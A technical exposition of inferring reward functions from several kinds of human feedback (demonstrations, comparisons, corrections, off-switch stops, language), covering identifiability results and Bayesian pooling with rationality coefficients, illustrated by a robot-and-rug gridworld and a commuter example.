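Trajectory comparisons are the simplest case. The choice set is the pair of trajectories shown, and each one grounds to itself. If the person prefers the long way to the straight path, the difference in counts is (−3, 0, 0), so −3w_rug ≥ 0 and w_rug can't be positive. The two paths have the same dirt and goal counts, so the comparison doesn't constrain those weights.

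With β = 1, the same answer is strong evidence that the rug weight is −1 rather than +1. A person whose rug weight is −1 picks the long way about 95% of the time, compared with about 5% for a person whose rug weight is +1. The answer therefore multiplies the odds of −1 over +1 by about 20, whereas with an infinite β it would have ruled out +1.

For a demonstration, the choice set is every trajectory the person could have shown. Someone who steers the robot along the long way has passed over the straight path, the dirty one and waiting, which gives three inequalities:

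w_rug ≤ 0, w_dirt ≤ 0, w_goal ≥ 0.

The constraints from the demonstration leave one eighth of all possible directions for the weight vector. They don't show whether dirt is worse than the rug, because the long way avoids both. If the person then compares the two bad paths and prefers the straight one to the dirty one, 3w_rug ≥ 2w_dirt, so a step in dirt is at least one and a half times as bad as a step on the rug. Together, the demonstration and this comparison leave about 5% of directions.

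Modeling a demonstration as a choice of a whole trajectory makes sense only if the person controls where each action leads. Larian and colleagues instead model it as a series of choices among actions, and score each action by its long-term value. This model is close to the soft-optimal agent of the earlier sections.

### Pushing the robot aside

In a physical correction, the robot is following a path ξ_R when a person pushes it, which changes its position at time t by Δq. The choice set contains all the pushes the person could have given, including none. The observer sees only one displaced point, so the grounding has to fill in the rest of the path. It picks the path that solves

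minimise ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²_A subject to ξ(0) = ξ_R(0), ξ(T) = ξ_R(T) and ξ(t) = ξ_R(t) + Δq.

The new path starts and ends where the old one did, passes through the displaced point, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original, with closeness defined by the matrix A. With ordinary distance, only the point at time t would move, and the robot would jump aside and straight back. Jeon and colleagues suggest A = KᵀK, where K takes differences between neighbouring points on the path. This penalizes abrupt changes, so the displacement spreads along the path. If K takes first differences, a push of two cells at the midpoint of a ten-step path moves the robot 0.4 cells aside after one step, 0.8 after two and 2 after five, and the displacement shrinks back to zero by the end.

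Suppose the robot in the example sets off straight across, and the person pushes it onto the long way. A push in the other direction would have sent it through the dirt. The correction implies w_rug ≤ 0 and w_dirt ≤ 0, but it doesn't constrain w_goal because every available push ends at the goal.

An observer could also assume a smaller choice set containing only the original path and the improved one, as Larian and colleagues do. The same push then gives w_rug ≤ 0 and doesn't constrain the dirt weight. How much the observer learns from a push therefore depends on which other pushes the observer thinks the person considered.

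### Switching the robot off

Here the choice set has two options, switching the robot off or leaving it on. Leaving it on maps to the path the robot was going to take. Switching it off maps to the path so far, followed by standing still for the remaining steps.

If the person switches the robot off just before it steps onto the rug, the halted path has counts (0, 0, 0) and the straight path (3, 0, 1). The inequality is

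3w_rug + w_goal ≤ 0.

Someone who didn't want the robot to reach the goal would also have pressed the button, so the stop alone doesn't prove that the rug is bad. Once a demonstration has established that the goal is good, we can infer from the stop that the reward for reaching it is at most three times the penalty for a step on the rug. Leaving the robot on is also a choice, so if a person lets it continue on the long way, we can infer that w_goal ≥ 0.

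Under this grounding, the timing of the stop matters. Suppose the person reacts one step late, after the robot enters the rug on its fourth step. The halted path then spends seven steps on the rug, and the inequality becomes 4w_rug ≥ w_goal. If the goal has positive weight, the rug must too, which is the opposite of what the person meant. A grounding in which the person lifts the robot off the rug after stopping it would avoid this.

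Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner based on how well it did compared with what they expected. They therefore treat praise as a choice of the robot's trajectory and punishment as a choice of the trajectory the person expected, which the observer may never see.

### Proxy rewards and the state of the world

An engineer may write a reward function and check that it works in a few training environments. Jeon and colleagues treat this proxy reward as evidence about the true one. Their choice set contains the rewards the engineer could have written, and they map each one to the behaviour it would produce in the training environments.

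Suppose the engineer writes a proxy reward of −1 for the rug, −1 for dirt and 5 for the goal. The robot takes the long way, as it should. If other proxies would have produced each of the other paths, the engineer's choice gives the same three inequalities as the demonstration, and every reward that makes the long way best remains feasible. If an observer treated these numbers as the true reward, the robot would choose badly in a second room that has no long way round. The proxy there gives 3 for the dirty path, 2 for the straight one and 0 for waiting, so the robot would go through the dirt, which is the worst of the three under the true weights.

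Jeon and colleagues illustrate how further feedback can narrow down the weights that a proxy reward leaves possible. A robot arm has to trade off efficiency, distance from a table and distance from a person. They approximate the possible weights with 1,371 points. A proxy reward that weights all three equally gives the right motion in two training environments, but so do many other weights, and some of these bring the arm too close to the person in two test environments. One improved trajectory and one comparison then rule out enough weights that all the remaining ones give the right motion in all four environments. The feedback follows the true weights perfectly, so the example shows how the constraints combine but not how real people would answer.

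The state of a room can also be evidence about the reward. If people have lived in a house for a while and a rug in the middle of the floor has not been stepped on, they have presumably been walking around it. Jeon and colleagues take this idea from Shah and colleagues. Their choice set contains the room's possible states, and each state grounds to the uniform distribution over all past trajectories that end in it.

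In the example, suppose the residents regularly cross to the goal by one of the three paths. An untrodden rug then grounds to an even mix of the dirty path and the long way, with average counts (0, 1, 1). A trodden rug grounds to the straight path. This gives the constraint w_dirt ≥ 3w_rug. If both weights are negative, dirt is at most three times as bad as the rug.

But the residents' behaviour doesn't support this limit, which arises only because, under the uniform grounding, half of those who avoided the rug are assumed to have gone through the dirt. The original method of Shah and co-authors instead weights each possible past by its probability under the reward, so at infinite β, a rug that nobody has walked on implies only that the best way round is at least as good as walking across.

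### Why the unspoken alternatives matter

Language raises the same grounding problem, because a robot can comply with most sentences in several ways. Jeon and colleagues ground an utterance to the uniform distribution over the trajectories that satisfy it. The choice set contains all the utterances the person might have used.

Suppose the person in the example can say four things:

| Utterance | Paths that satisfy it | Average counts (rug, dirt, goal) | Expected true reward |
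|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep out of the dirt" | straight, long, waiting | 1, 0, 2/3 | 1/3 |
| "Keep off the rug" | dirty, long, waiting | 0, 2/3, 2/3 | 0 |
| "Go to the goal" | straight, dirty, long | 1, 2/3, 1 | −1/3 |
| "Stay where you are" | waiting | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A perfectly rational person says "Keep out of the dirt". A robot that reads this literally can comply by standing still. A robot that also considers what the person could have said instead obtains three inequalities:

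- 3w_rug ≥ 2w_dirt, because the person didn't say "Keep off the rug"
- w_goal ≤ −2w_dirt, because they didn't say "Go to the goal"
- 3w_rug + 2w_goal ≥ 0, because they didn't say "Stay where you are"

The third implies that if the rug is bad, the goal must be good, even though the person never mentioned the goal. Standing still can no longer be the best response. Linguists call this inference pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues note that their model of language is equivalent to a standard account of it, the rational speech acts model.

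The conclusion depends on the list of alternatives. Without "Stay where you are", the third inequality disappears, and the robot can't rule out that the person would prefer it not to reach the goal. Adding a sentence can cause a worse error. "Take the long way round" grounds to the long path alone and has an expected true reward of 2, so a perfectly rational speaker would always use it. If the observer includes it in the choice set and the person still says "Keep out of the dirt", the model implies w_goal ≤ 3w_rug. If w_rug is negative, w_goal must then be negative too. A real person may not have thought of the longer route, or may have preferred a familiar phrase, but the model has no term for either possibility.

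With only four paths, it is easy to list which trajectories satisfy each sentence. For ordinary speech, the robot has to learn this mapping from sentences to trajectories, and a large language model can supply some of the knowledge. But *PragReST* (2026) cites studies from 2023 to 2025 in which language models struggled to infer what speakers left unsaid, and it introduces a system for training them in pragmatic reasoning to address this.

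### Instructions and descriptions

An instruction such as "Take the long way round" specifies what to do in the current situation, while a description such as "Dirt is twice as bad as the rug" specifies what is good in general. This description gives the equation w_dirt = 2w_rug, which holds in every room and confines the weights to a plane instead of a half-space. A description that includes a value, such as "a step in dirt has a reward of −2", also fixes the scale of the weights, which choices leave undetermined.

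An instruction to take the long way round, read literally, is useless in a room that has no long way round. The robot can use it there only by inferring which rewards would have made it a good instruction in the original room, and the instruction is informative only about features on which the options in that room differed.

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) studied when people use each form. In their game, a guide advises tourists who pick mushrooms. The nine kinds of mushroom combine three colours with three textures, and each colour and texture adds a fixed amount to a mushroom's value. The tourist picks one mushroom from a patch of three different kinds. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones.

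The researchers model a guide who values an utterance u by the reward it brings a literal-minded tourist over H patches:

U(u) = (1/H) U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) U_future(u)

U_present is the reward in the visible patch, and U_future is the average reward over all possible patches. An instruction names one kind of mushroom, and a tourist who can't find it picks at random. Any given kind appears in only a third of the possible patches, so instructions are best when the horizon H is 1 and lose their value as H grows. A description gives the value of one colour or texture, which helps wherever that feature appears. In simulations, guides who could use both instructions and descriptions switched entirely to descriptions at long horizons.

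A pragmatic tourist reverses this model to infer the feature values from what the guide said. If the tourist doesn't know how far ahead the guide was thinking (H), they can infer that too. An instruction suggests that the guide was concerned with the present patch, so the tourist generalises cautiously, while a description suggests that the guide was thinking further ahead.

The researchers tested the model with 99 participants acting as guides, who chose 2,772 utterances from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. Participants mostly gave instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch, and mostly gave descriptions when the tourist was visiting two or four. The researchers compared several ways of interpreting the same utterances. They also used each interpretation as the starting point for a learner that continues by trial and error, and measured the learner's regret, the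 reward it loses by not always picking the best mushroom.

| Interpretation | Average reward in a random patch | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assuming H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assuming H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, H known | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, H inferred | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Picking at random would earn 0 on average, and picking with perfect knowledge would earn 1.75. A pragmatic listener therefore earns a little over half that from one utterance. The listener earned slightly more when it inferred H than when it knew H, which suggests that people didn't follow the model exactly.

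Pragmatic interpretation raised the average reward by 0.42 for the 1,203 instructions but lowered it by 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions. The modelled guide cares only about the tourist's reward and so is willing to exaggerate, for example by saying that spotted mushrooms are worth 2 when they are worth 1. Real participants nearly always told the truth, so the pragmatic listener wrongly discounted true descriptions. On these figures, a listener that interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have earned between 0.97 and 0.98.

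### Free text that mixes the two

Participants in Sumers and colleagues' study had to choose one form or the other, but ordinary sentences often combine the two. Someone who asks a booking assistant for "the JetBlue flight" identifies a flight and hints that the airline is what matters. If that flight is also the most expensive on the list, they could have called it "the expensive one" but named the airline instead.

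Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, model this with a speaker who mixes two aims:

P(u|w,M) = α P_action(u|w,M) + (1 − α) P_reward(u|w)

M is the set of flights on offer. P_action is the probability of the utterance if the speaker only wants the listener to book the right flight now, and P_reward is its probability if they only want to describe their preferences. α is comparable to Sumers and colleagues' horizon, and α = 1 means the speaker thinks only of the present choice. Lin and colleagues fix α at 0.5 instead of inferring it.

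The researchers collected 2,568 utterances from 813 games between pairs of online workers. One player received a hidden reward with eight weights, for features such as airline, price and number of stops, and described the flight they wanted from a set of three. The other player booked a flight or asked for another description. Each game lasted up to six rounds, with new flights each time. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate the two probabilities and tested the inferred rewards on 1,000 random sets of three flights.

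The combined model chose the best flight 59.1% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A model that used only the flight the person seemed to mean reached 52.8%, and one that used only the description of preferences reached 57.8%. Knowing three randomly chosen weights exactly, and nothing about the other five, would give 60.2%. These figures come from the 91 games in which the players communicated best, so they may overstate the accuracy of all the models.

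People tend to mention their strongest preferences first and then repeat them, so their words help most in the early rounds. Each new flight they ask for also constrains the weights they never mention, so their choices keep adding evidence in later rounds. The best way to combine the two kinds of evidence differs from sentence to sentence. When Lin and colleagues picked whichever single-source model did better in each round, accuracy rose to 62.9%, though picking this way requires knowing the answer.

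### Language that says what a demonstration was about

Demonstrations have the opposite weakness. They show how much of one thing a person will trade for another, but a robot that sees a path curve away from a laptop may not be able to tell whether the demonstrator cared about the laptop, a nearby person or the curve itself. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) therefore uses spoken corrections to determine which features belong in the reward and demonstrations to determine their weights. This restricts the reward to known features, as in the previous section, but here the person supplies the list by speaking.

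*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) applies the idea to a robot arm that hands over a mug. The state has 19 components, such as the positions of the gripper, a laptop and a person. Given a demonstration and an instruction like "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks each component as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant component and penalises the reward function if its output changes, so the learned reward tends to ignore those components.

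When an instruction leaves out the object, as in "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points to infer what the person was avoiding. The clarified instruction then helps interpret the demonstration. In a test with six simple preferences, the model's suggestions included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time. The relevance marks had an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and omissions, with 1 as perfect) of 0.67 for vague instructions, 0.78 after clarification and 0.88 for clear instructions.

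In simulation, an earlier method that simply gave the instruction to the reward function as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform comparably. On a real robot, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the gap in true reward between the chosen trajectories and the best ones was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method.

Marking a component as irrelevant is a strong constraint because it sets the component's influence on the reward to zero. A wrong mark therefore excludes the true reward from the feasible set. Hwang and colleagues found that deleting the marked components worked poorly with the language model's imperfect marks, while the penalty, which the demonstrations can partly override, worked well. However, they derived their simulated instructions from the true reward. Lin and colleagues' players mentioned mainly their strongest preferences, so a robot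 that treats every unmentioned feature as irrelevant may miss the weaker ones.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, have the robot do the talking. They give each feature its own rationality coefficient, to represent how carefully the person attended to it:

P(ξ|w) ∝ exp(Σ β_i w_i Φ_i(ξ))

Only the product β_i w_i affects the demonstrations. If the distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations, the person may not care about the laptop (w_i = 0) or may have been too busy keeping the mug upright to think of it (β_i = 0). More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations. So the robot looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, names them in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. It then assumes a high β_i for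 the named feature, so if the feature still varies widely, the person probably doesn't care about it.

In a study with 12 participants and a real robot arm, having the robot name the feature raised the quality of the learned behaviour by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test trajectories. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and showing participants what the robot had learned so far lowered it by 0.016. The differences are statistically clear but small. The robot always named the right feature in this study, which it would not always do on its own. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) extends the approach to trajectory comparisons, adding a sentence before the questions to name the feature they are meant to clarify.

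## What each kind of feedback can determine, alone and together

More feedback of the same kind eventually stops shrinking the feasible set. Skalse and colleagues work out what demonstrations and comparisons each leave undetermined about the reward, assuming unlimited data of one kind from one environment. They let the reward depend on the whole transition, R(s,a,s'), and list the changes to it that would not affect the data.

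| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | A new value for every state, and any positive shortfall for each action the expert avoids |
| Soft-optimal demonstrations | Potential shaping, and any shift of reward between next states that keeps each action's average |
| Noiseless comparisons, whole trajectories | At least positive scaling, and potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states |
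| Noiseless comparisons, fragments | Positive scaling and, in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the individual rewards and keeps zeros at zero |
| Noisy comparisons, whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons, fragments | None |

A whole trajectory begins in one of the environment's starting states and continues indefinitely, while a fragment can begin anywhere and have any finite length. For noisy comparisons, the observer knows exactly how often the person picks each option, and these frequencies follow the reward-rational formula with a known β. No kind of data constrains the reward for transitions that can't happen, and whole trajectories also don't constrain it for transitions that can't be reached from any starting state.

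### Demonstrations

The result for optimal demonstrations assumes an expert who takes every optimal action some of the time. A reward R₂ then fits the behaviour of an expert with reward R₁ if and only if some function Ψ satisfies

Σ T(s'|s,a) [R₂(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Ψ is the optimal value function for R₂. The rewards that fit are those of the earlier construction for perfect experts, except that the penalty for an avoided action must now be above zero.

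Recordings of an optimal expert leave even more of the reward function undetermined, because they cover only the states the expert visits. If a driver never takes the mountain road, the rewards along it can be almost anything, as long as taking it would be no better than the route the driver chose.

For a soft-optimal agent, the undetectable changes to the reward are potential shaping and shifts of reward between next states that keep each action's average reward the same. The agent responds only to that average, so adding 1 for one of two equally likely next states and subtracting 1 for the other does not affect its behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for an agent that chooses noisily but values each action as if it would act optimally afterwards. Skalse (2025) adds in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*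 that all the rewards in this feasible set rank every policy in the environment in the same order.

### Comparisons with known frequencies

Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal the reward of every possible transition. The proof compares a one-step fragment with an empty one, which has a total reward of 0. If the person picks the one-step fragment with probability p, then

R(s,a,s') = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)).

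In the two-state example, with β = 1, a person would choose one step of staying in A over the empty fragment about 73% of the time, which implies that the step's reward is 1. The empty fragment's total reward is always zero, so comparisons with it determine even the harmless additive constant. If all fragments had the same length, adding a constant to the reward would raise every total equally, and the comparisons couldn't determine the constant.

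Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal less, because shaping changes the total reward of a trajectory that starts in s₀ by −Φ(s₀) and so can't affect a comparison between two trajectories with the same start. It does affect a comparison between trajectories with different starts, unless Φ has the same value at both. In the two-state example, staying in A forever is worth 2 and staying in B forever is worth 0, so a person with the true reward picks A about 88% of the time. A person with the second reward, which produces the same behaviour at γ = 0.5, would pick A 79% of the time.

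If every trajectory starts in the same state, comparisons between trajectories cannot rule out any potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues remark in an appendix that noisy trajectory comparisons and soft-optimal policies leave the same ambiguity if the reward depends only on the state and action. By their theorems, this requires a single starting state, because the comparisons can determine more when there are several.

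The same problem arises for any set of items that people compare in pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the standard condition for estimating the items' values up to one constant: however the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that beat an item in the other. If people only compare poems with poems and essays with essays, each group has its own unknown constant. Likewise, trajectories with different starting states form separate groups until someone compares trajectories from different groups.

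### What an ordering leaves out

Suppose a commuter makes a single trip. Taking the train gives her a reward of 1. Driving gives her 3 if the road is clear and 0 if there is a jam, and jams occur half the time. Driving gives her 1.5 on average, so she should drive.

Without noise, her comparisons show only that she prefers a clear drive to the train and the train to a jam. Rewards of 1.5 for a clear drive, 1 for the train and 0 for a jam would produce the same answers, but driving would then average 0.75, and she should take the train. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons are not always enough to compute an optimal policy, although most of the other data sources they study are enough in a fixed environment.

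With β = 1, we can tell whether a clear drive is worth 3 or 1.5 from how often she chooses it over the train. She would choose it 88% of the time if it were worth 3, and 62% of the time if 1.5. In general, the log-odds of a choice equal β times the difference in total reward. The noise is useful because she makes more mistakes when the options are close in total reward.

How much an ordering reveals depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues construct an environment with a single state and two actions worth 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice earns as much as taking the second once. If a person reports this tie, we know the ratio between the two rewards but not their scale. The commuter's single trip contains no such tie, so the ratio is unknown too. The table therefore gives only a minimum for noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories.

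Another remedy is to let the person compare gambles. Suppose a jam is worth 0 to the commuter, the train 1 and a clear drive 3. She will prefer the train to the car when the chance of a jam exceeds two thirds. We can infer from that threshold that a clear drive is three times as far above a jam as the train is. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons of all such gambles determine the reward up to positive scaling and potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories determine only slightly more, because they also fix the scale.

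Noise helps only when the error rate depends on the size of the difference. A person who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however large the difference, reveals only an ordering. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) makes the same distinction in optimisation, where exact comparisons can't recover a function's gradient but the frequencies of smoothly varying errors reveal something about the size of a difference. Its smooth models include both the logistic formula used here and Thurstone's, which has normally distributed errors. The choice between them affects the inferred reward. Under the logistic formula, a 99% preference implies a difference 4.6 times as large as a 73% preference does, compared with 3.8 times under Thurstone's.

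### Whether the commuter likes sunshine

Now suppose the commuter travels every day, and each day is equally likely to be sunny or cloudy. She gets an extra reward of 1 on sunny days. Her choices can't reveal this extra reward, because they don't affect the weather.

The result for soft-optimal demonstrations gives the same answer. If γ = 0.5 and the potential is −1.5 on sunny days and −0.5 on cloudy ones, tomorrow's potential averages −1. The shaping term then averages 0.5 × (−1) + 1.5 = 1 on a sunny day and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 on a cloudy one. Her liking for sunshine is therefore potential shaping combined with a shift of reward between next states, and she drives about 62% of the time whether or not she likes sunshine.

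A comparison can reveal how much a person values sunny weather. The observer describes two days that are identical except for the weather and asks which she would rather have. With β = 1, if she chooses the sunny day 73% of the time, the difference in reward is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Even after 100 independent answers, the 95% interval is about 0.55 to 1.45. A person who hears the same question 100 times may repeat her first answer, so in practice the observer has to vary the question.

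Her behaviour is still useful if her answers are noiseless. Those answers can show that she prefers sun, but they cannot show how much reward it adds without a scale. Her daily choices supply a scale, because driving 62% of the time means the car is worth 0.5 more than the train on average. The observer can then ask her to choose between a sunny day on the train and a cloudy day in the car, with the traffic unknown. If she picks the train, sunshine is worth more than 0.5, which neither her answers nor her daily choices could have shown alone.

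Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if each of two data sources is affected by some change to the reward that doesn't affect the other, using both leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either one alone. The theorem doesn't quantify the reduction, and it doesn't apply when one source already provides all the information in the other. For example, in a single environment where every state is reachable, unlimited noisy comparisons of whole trajectories reveal everything about the reward that soft-optimal demonstrations do, so adding the demonstrations wouldn't reduce the ambiguity further.

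With limited data, different kinds of feedback can complement each other even when the theorem doesn't apply. In a gridworld, *MAVRL* (2026) finds that demonstrations give confident reward estimates along the expert's path but leave large areas uncertain. Comparisons cover more of the grid but can overestimate the reward of states that trajectories often pass through. Ratings identify the goal but provide little information about the area around it, and stops identify bad areas but don't show where to go. A model trained on all four closely reconstructs the true reward.

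### Five queries or unlimited queries

Larian and colleagues measure how quickly feedback narrows down the reward when the person giving it makes no errors. They use a small gridworld with two kinds of cell, so the reward has two weights and the feasible region is a wedge of a disk. They draw random queries, apply the resulting inequalities and record how much of the disk is left.

With five queries of each kind, demonstrations leave the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. Counting by queries favors demonstrations, because each one supplies inequalities for every state it passes through. A demonstration that visits five states with four actions each can give up to 15 inequalities, whereas a comparison gives one. The ranking could change if feedback were measured by the number of inequalities or the minutes of the person's time instead.

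With unlimited queries, comparisons leave the smallest region of possible reward functions, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Comparisons can rank bad options against one another, which demonstrations never do. With budgets of 1 to 20 queries, the range Larian and colleagues tested, demonstrations always leave the smallest region, and comparisons only come close at 15 or more. Larian and colleagues write that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but this doesn't happen in that range.

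### Whether comparisons are strictly better

Larian and colleagues state that unlimited comparisons leave a region of reward functions strictly inside the one left by demonstrations (Proposition 1), by corrections (Proposition 2) or by stops (Proposition 3). The basic argument in all three cases is that the feedback implies one trajectory is at least as good as another, and a complete set of comparisons already includes that pair.

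In the room with the rug, the demonstration of the long way left one eighth of all directions for the weights. Comparing every pair of paths gives the full order: long way, waiting, straight across, through the dirt. This order requires

w_goal ≥ 0, 3w_rug + w_goal ≤ 0 and 3w_rug ≥ 2w_dirt,

which leaves about 2.7% of directions. Here comparisons are strictly better.

The word "strictly" is wrong, because a demonstration and a comparison can leave the same half-space. Suppose the environment has only two trajectories, both from the same start, and the true reward ranks ξ₁ above ξ₂. A demonstration of ξ₁ gives w·(Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂)) ≥ 0, and the only possible comparison gives the same inequality.

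The appendix adds an assumption that excludes this case. For demonstrations, corrections and stops alike, some comparison must rule out a region of positive volume that the other feedback leaves open. This is almost the conclusion itself. Without the assumption, the argument can show only that comparisons are at least as good, and even that needs some further conditions:

- **Demonstrations.** If two trajectories are equally good and both optimal, demonstrating both forces their rewards to be equal. The definition of the comparison region includes only pairs in which one trajectory is strictly better, so it misses this equality. The person must also be able to answer "equally good".
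- **Corrections.** A correction compares two paths from the same start. If the environment has only one starting state, unlimited corrections can cover every pair that comparisons can, and neither is better. The appendix therefore asks for at least two starting states, and for some comparison between them that the corrections don't already imply.
- **Stops.** A stop compares continuing with standing still, so it constrains only the features of cells on that one path. Stops on many paths can together cover all the features, which is why the proof needs the added assumption. The halted path must also be one that the environment allows. If the robot can't normally stand still, a stop provides a comparison that isn't in the set.

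The formal definitions of corrections and stops also don't require the corrected or halted path to be better than the original under the true reward, although the argument depends on this. As written, they include corrections that make the path worse and stops that interrupt good behaviour.

Propositions 1 to 3 also concern people who never make errors. If demonstrations are soft-optimal, they reveal how much better one action is than another. Noiseless comparisons may not reveal this, so neither source is always better.

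### What a comparison asks of the person

A demonstrator only has to act in the situation at hand, while someone comparing trajectories has to imagine situations that may never have occurred, follow each one to the end and add up its discounted reward. Collecting a complete set of comparisons is also impractical. With four actions and ten steps, a deterministic environment has about a million trajectories from each starting state, which form about 550 billion pairs.

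The person also has to accept the description as given. If the commuter imagines that trains run on time when it is sunny, her answer reflects how much she values punctuality as well as sunshine, even though the observer said the two days were otherwise equal.

Comparing options is physically easier than demonstrating by hand. *Asking Smarter Questions* compared workload ratings from people who answered preference questions about a robot arm with existing ratings from a separate group who moved the arm themselves. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the demonstrations. The study found no evidence that the questions required more mental effort, but each group had only 12 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

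What feedback can determine also depends on what people judge. The formulas above assume that people judge a trajectory by its total reward, but they may instead judge by regret, which is how much worse an agent's decisions are than the best ones available. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites Knox and co-authors (2024) for the finding that regret has better identifiability properties. On the commuter's single trip, driving has no regret and taking the train has a regret of 0.5, whatever the traffic. If she judges by regret, even noiseless answers would show that she should drive. But an observer who thought she was judging outcomes would conclude that she likes a jam as much as a clear road.

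Finally, how often people choose an option may reflect more than its reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of choosing option i over option j as

β_ij (v_i − v_j) + η_ij,

where v is the reward, β_ij is the attention the person pays to the difference, and η_ij is a default tendency to pick one of the two regardless of reward. Its Proposition 3 shows that *any* rewards fit *any* choice frequencies strictly between 0 and 1 if the defaults are free to vary. The commuter's 73% could mean that sunshine is worth 1 and she pays full attention, that it is worth 2 and she pays half as much, or that it is worth nothing and she tends to say "sunny" by habit. Ruling out defaults helps only partly. If her attention is positive but can differ from pair to pair, the frequencies again reveal only which option she prefers, and the advantage of noisy comparisons over noiseless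 ones disappears.

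## Pooling the feedback in one estimate

Once an observer has chosen a choice set, a grounding function and a rationality coefficient for each piece of feedback, one formula combines them all. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the n choices:

P(c₁, …, cₙ|r) = Π exp(βᵢ r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ r(ψᵢ(c)))

The product runs over the pieces of feedback, each with its own βᵢ, and each sum runs over the options in that piece's choice set. The observer then updates the prior P(r) by Bayes' rule, as with a single choice. If every βᵢ is infinite, this is equivalent to intersecting the half-spaces from the earlier sections.

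In the room with the rug, suppose the observer knows that a step in dirt is worth −2 and the goal is worth 2. It wants to know whether a step on the rug is worth −1 or 0. The person demonstrates the long way round, prefers it to the straight path in a comparison, and on another run switches the robot off just before it steps onto the rug. Demonstrating is harder than answering a question or pressing a button, so the observer assumes a lower β for the demonstration.

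| Feedback | β | Probability if the rug is worth −1 | Probability if the rug is worth 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.5 | 0.579 | 0.399 | 1.45 |
| Comparison | 1 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 1.91 |
| Stop | 1 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 6.13 |

The ratios multiply to about 17, so an observer who started with even odds is now 94% sure that the rug is bad. The stop contributes most because someone who didn't mind the rug would have let the robot go on to the goal.

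### Counting one judgement twice

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the pieces of feedback are conditionally independent given the reward, meaning that one piece would not help someone who already knew the reward to predict the next.

Suppose sunshine either adds 1 to the commuter's reward for a day or takes 1 away, and both are equally likely at first. With β = 1, she picks the day she really prefers 73% of the time, so one answer should make the observer 73% confident. If the observer records that same answer twice, the formula gives 88%, and if five times, 99.3%, even though the answer is still right only 73% of the time.

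Duplicate feedback is easy to miss when it takes different forms. Someone may push a robot off the rug and then, in a comparison, pick the new path over the old one. The log contains a correction and a comparison, but the person may have made only one judgement.

A false belief can also cause the same error in several pieces of feedback. Someone who thinks a washable rug is an antique will steer around it, push the robot off it and choose paths that avoid it. Mixing kinds of feedback protects against errors specific to one kind, such as clumsy joystick control, but not against a false belief that affects them all.

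### What pooling reveals about β

Pooling still can't separate β from the scale of the reward, since only their product enters the formula, but it can show how β compares between two kinds of feedback. Suppose the commuter drives on 62% of days but picks the car 82% of the time when a survey describes the same choice, with the traffic unknown. The log-odds are about 0.5 and 1.5. Both equal β times the same difference in reward, so β is about three times as high for her survey answers as for her daily choices. The car's reward could still exceed the train's by 0.5, with β values of 1 and 3, or by 5, with β values of 0.1 and 0.3.

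The ratio is known only because both kinds of feedback concern the same difference in reward. If the survey covered only the weather and her daily choices involved only the car and the train, even the ratio would be unknown.

The ratio of the β values determines which piece of feedback has more influence when two disagree. Suppose someone steers a robot straight across the rug with an awkward joystick and then says they would have preferred the long way. The observer treats both as choices between those two paths and starts with two equally likely candidates for the rug weight, −1 and +1. With equal β values, the two choices cancel out. With β = 0.1 for steering and 1 for the answer, the observer is 94% sure that the rug is bad. If the two values are swapped, this falls to 6%.

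### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

Researchers often set β to 1, or to some other fixed value, for all kinds of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead estimate it separately for each kind. They give a person a known reward to pursue, collect feedback, and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable:

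β̂ = argmax Σ log P(cᵢ|r_known, β)

This also requires fixing the scale of the reward. Ghosal and colleagues require the vector of weights to have length 1 for every reward, which sets the units of β. They note that, with the scale fixed, one could also fit β without knowing the reward, by averaging over the possible rewards.

(Their printed formula for demonstrations weights the bonus for random choices by 1, where the soft-optimal equations have 1/β. Taken literally, this would make the scale matter in tasks with more than one step.)

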